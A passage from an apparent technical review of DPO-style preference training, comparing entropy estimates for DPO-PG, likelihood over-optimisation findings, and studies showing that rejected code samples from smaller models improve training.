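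The two kinds of test also differ in format. The software that Won and colleagues used for question answering normally scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the offered answers. The model writes nothing, so rambling or repetition cannot lower its score. Arena-Hard scores are based on whole written answers, so style and length count. DPO-PG's advantage could come from the format as well as the factual content.

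### Two estimates of one entropy

Won and colleagues found that DPO-PG's DID had lower entropy than DPO's in most cases, and they connect this with DPO-PG's better question answering and weaker open-ended answers. But the entropy is hard to measure, because the formula for the DID sums over every possible text.

They used two methods. The first trains a model to fit the preference data without a reference model, which in theory converges to the DID, and measures the entropy of its output. The second starts from a model that DPO has already trained. It pairs that model's answers with the reference model's, treats the trained model's answers as the preferred ones, and fits a further model to these pairs. If every stage of training converges, both methods estimate the same quantity for a given $\beta$. For Mistral 7B on Magpie-Pro, they gave:

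| $\beta$ | From the preference data | From the DPO-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 882 | 426 |
| 0.1 | 694 | 236 |
| 0.05 | 731 | 376 |
| 0.02 | 710 | 334 |

The reference model's entropy was 418. Every estimate in the first column is higher, which Won and colleagues cite as evidence that the preferences have high entropy and make the model spread out. But three of the four estimates in the second column are lower, which by the same criterion would mean sharpening. So at least one of the methods must be far from what the theory assumes.

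They flag only the entropy estimate of 236 as an outlier, because a well-trained final model should give more probability to answers that DPO made relatively more likely. In this run it did so for only 28.1% of prompts, below the 50% expected by chance. The check supports discarding the estimate, but this was also the DPO run with the best Arena-Hard score on that dataset, and the estimate was lower than DPO-PG's 264.

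Entropy also does not track quality among the DPO runs. On both datasets, the run with the highest DID entropy had the lowest Arena-Hard win rate of the four. Its entropy was 426 and its win rate 18.5% on Magpie-Pro, compared with 651 and 25.4% on Magpie-G27. The Magpie-G27 entropy estimate is harder to dismiss because it did much better on the convergence check, at 80.4%. The other three Magpie-G27 runs do improve as entropy rises, but their entropy estimates span only about 42 units.

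These figures are totals for whole responses, so a model that writes longer answers will tend to have a higher entropy even if each word is equally predictable. They also describe the DID, not the trained model. A direct test would compare the per-token entropy of the model's own output before and after DPO. This would help settle a conflict with Ren and Sutherland, who found that DPO concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, likewise argue that the RLHF objective rewards degenerate, deterministic solutions and that DPO inherits the problem. Both effects could occur in one model if its output distribution spreads out in some contexts and sharpens in others.

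### Likelihood over-optimisation

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, drew a similar distinction between knowledge and open-ended writing without using the theory of differential information. They found that, in DPO and related methods, raising the likelihood of the better responses or widening the margin did not reliably improve the model, and either could make it worse. They call this likelihood over-optimisation.

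In their results, a higher likelihood went with better memorization of facts, while a slightly lower one went with more varied output and better performance on unfamiliar requests. A plausible reason is that a factual question has few correct answers, so concentrating on the chosen one does little harm. A request for advice or a story has many good answers, and a model that concentrates on the wording of the one in its training data may learn less about what made it good.

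Lowering the likelihood helps only up to a point, because too much variety makes the output noisy. Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both based on the model's $k$ most likely tokens at each step. One is a drop in the total probability of these tokens, which means more probability is going to unlikely tokens. The other is a drop in the entropy among them, which means the probability is concentrating on one or two of them. Unlike the chosen response's log-probability, these measures describe what the model is likely to write instead.

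This pattern fits several earlier results. On GSM8K, Jian and colleagues' small Qwen model lost accuracy with DPO but gained accuracy with a method that included continued fine-tuning. TAB-PO, which supports uncertain tokens in the chosen response, helped most clearly on record extraction, where only one answer is correct. By contrast, DPO-Shift at $f = 0.95$ made the chosen responses far more likely but did not improve the MT-Bench score.

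But whether a higher chosen likelihood helps does not depend only on the type of task. Reward calibration helped Pythia-2.8B preserve the chosen likelihood, and the calibrated model usually beat ordinary DPO on open-ended requests. A small model whose training has gone badly may benefit from a higher chosen likelihood on almost any task, while a larger model whose chosen likelihood has fallen moderately may not benefit at all.

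### Chosen responses from a stronger model

Who wrote the chosen responses should matter too. Raising the likelihood of a chosen response teaches the model a worse answer if it can already write something better than both responses in the pair. Imitation is more useful when the chosen response comes from a stronger model, and by the KL argument, the response's likelihood then has more room to rise.

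Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, studied the second case and included the control that the first DPO-PG comparison lacked. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first on about 76,000 GPT-4o solutions that had passed automatic tests, then with DPO on about 24,000 new problems. For each new problem, the chosen response was a GPT-4o solution that had passed the tests, and the rejected response was a program that had failed at least one. Among models of the same size, only the source of the rejected programs varied.

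The control continued fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone. Another run used DPO with gibberish of matching length as the rejected responses. The two performed almost equally for the three larger models, so lowering the likelihood of just any rejected text was not enough to help. Real failed programs worked better than gibberish, even when Cai and colleagues assigned them to the wrong problems. For the 7B model, these mismatched programs raised the success rate by 1.28 percentage points over gibberish. Even with their code scrambled, they beat gibberish at every model size, by 0.73 points for the 14B model.

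These models therefore learned something from training against rejected responses that they did not learn from imitating good solutions. DPO-PG removes most of that training signal to keep the likelihood of the chosen response from falling. This may partly explain why it did poorly on Arena-Hard, although code with automatic tests is a very different task from Arena-Hard, and Cai and colleagues did not test DPO-PG.

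Rejected programs worked best when they came from models smaller than the one being trained. For the 14B model, replacing failures from its own family at the same size with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate from 59.73% to 63.28%. Mixing the two sources gave results in between, which improved as the small model's share grew. On both code and mathematics, the best smaller source worked better than the model's own failures at every size.

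Cai and colleagues explain this partly by how likely the rejected program is under the reference model. A model's own failures are often near misses. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a near miss might return zero when all the numbers are negative, while a weaker model's program might return the smallest number. The near miss shares most of its code with the correct answer, so lowering its likelihood also works against much of the correct code.

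To separate the effect of likelihood from that of source size, they had each source write eight programs per problem and selected either the likelier or the less likely ones. They kept only problems where the selected programs passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. Training on the less likely programs gave better results for every source. With a 1.5B source, the 14B model solved 63.14% of problems after training on them and 61.88% after training on the likelier ones.

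This agrees with the similarity account but fits poorly with the squeezing account, under which unlikely rejected responses should lower the chosen response's likelihood the most. The drop may have been small, since the models trained for only one pass at a low learning rate. Or the chosen response may have become less likely without the model getting worse. Cai and colleagues also tracked likelihoods during training, but these did not predict which source of rejected programs would produce the better model.

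Cai and colleagues held the chosen responses fixed, so studies that vary them are also needed. Cai and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2026), who found that the quality of the chosen response often matters more than its contrast with the rejected one, and Li and Khashabi (2025), who found that the effect of mixing a model's own responses with other models' depends on the task. Raising the likelihood of chosen responses gives the model something worth imitating when those responses are good, but can teach it little when they are merely the better of two mediocre answers.
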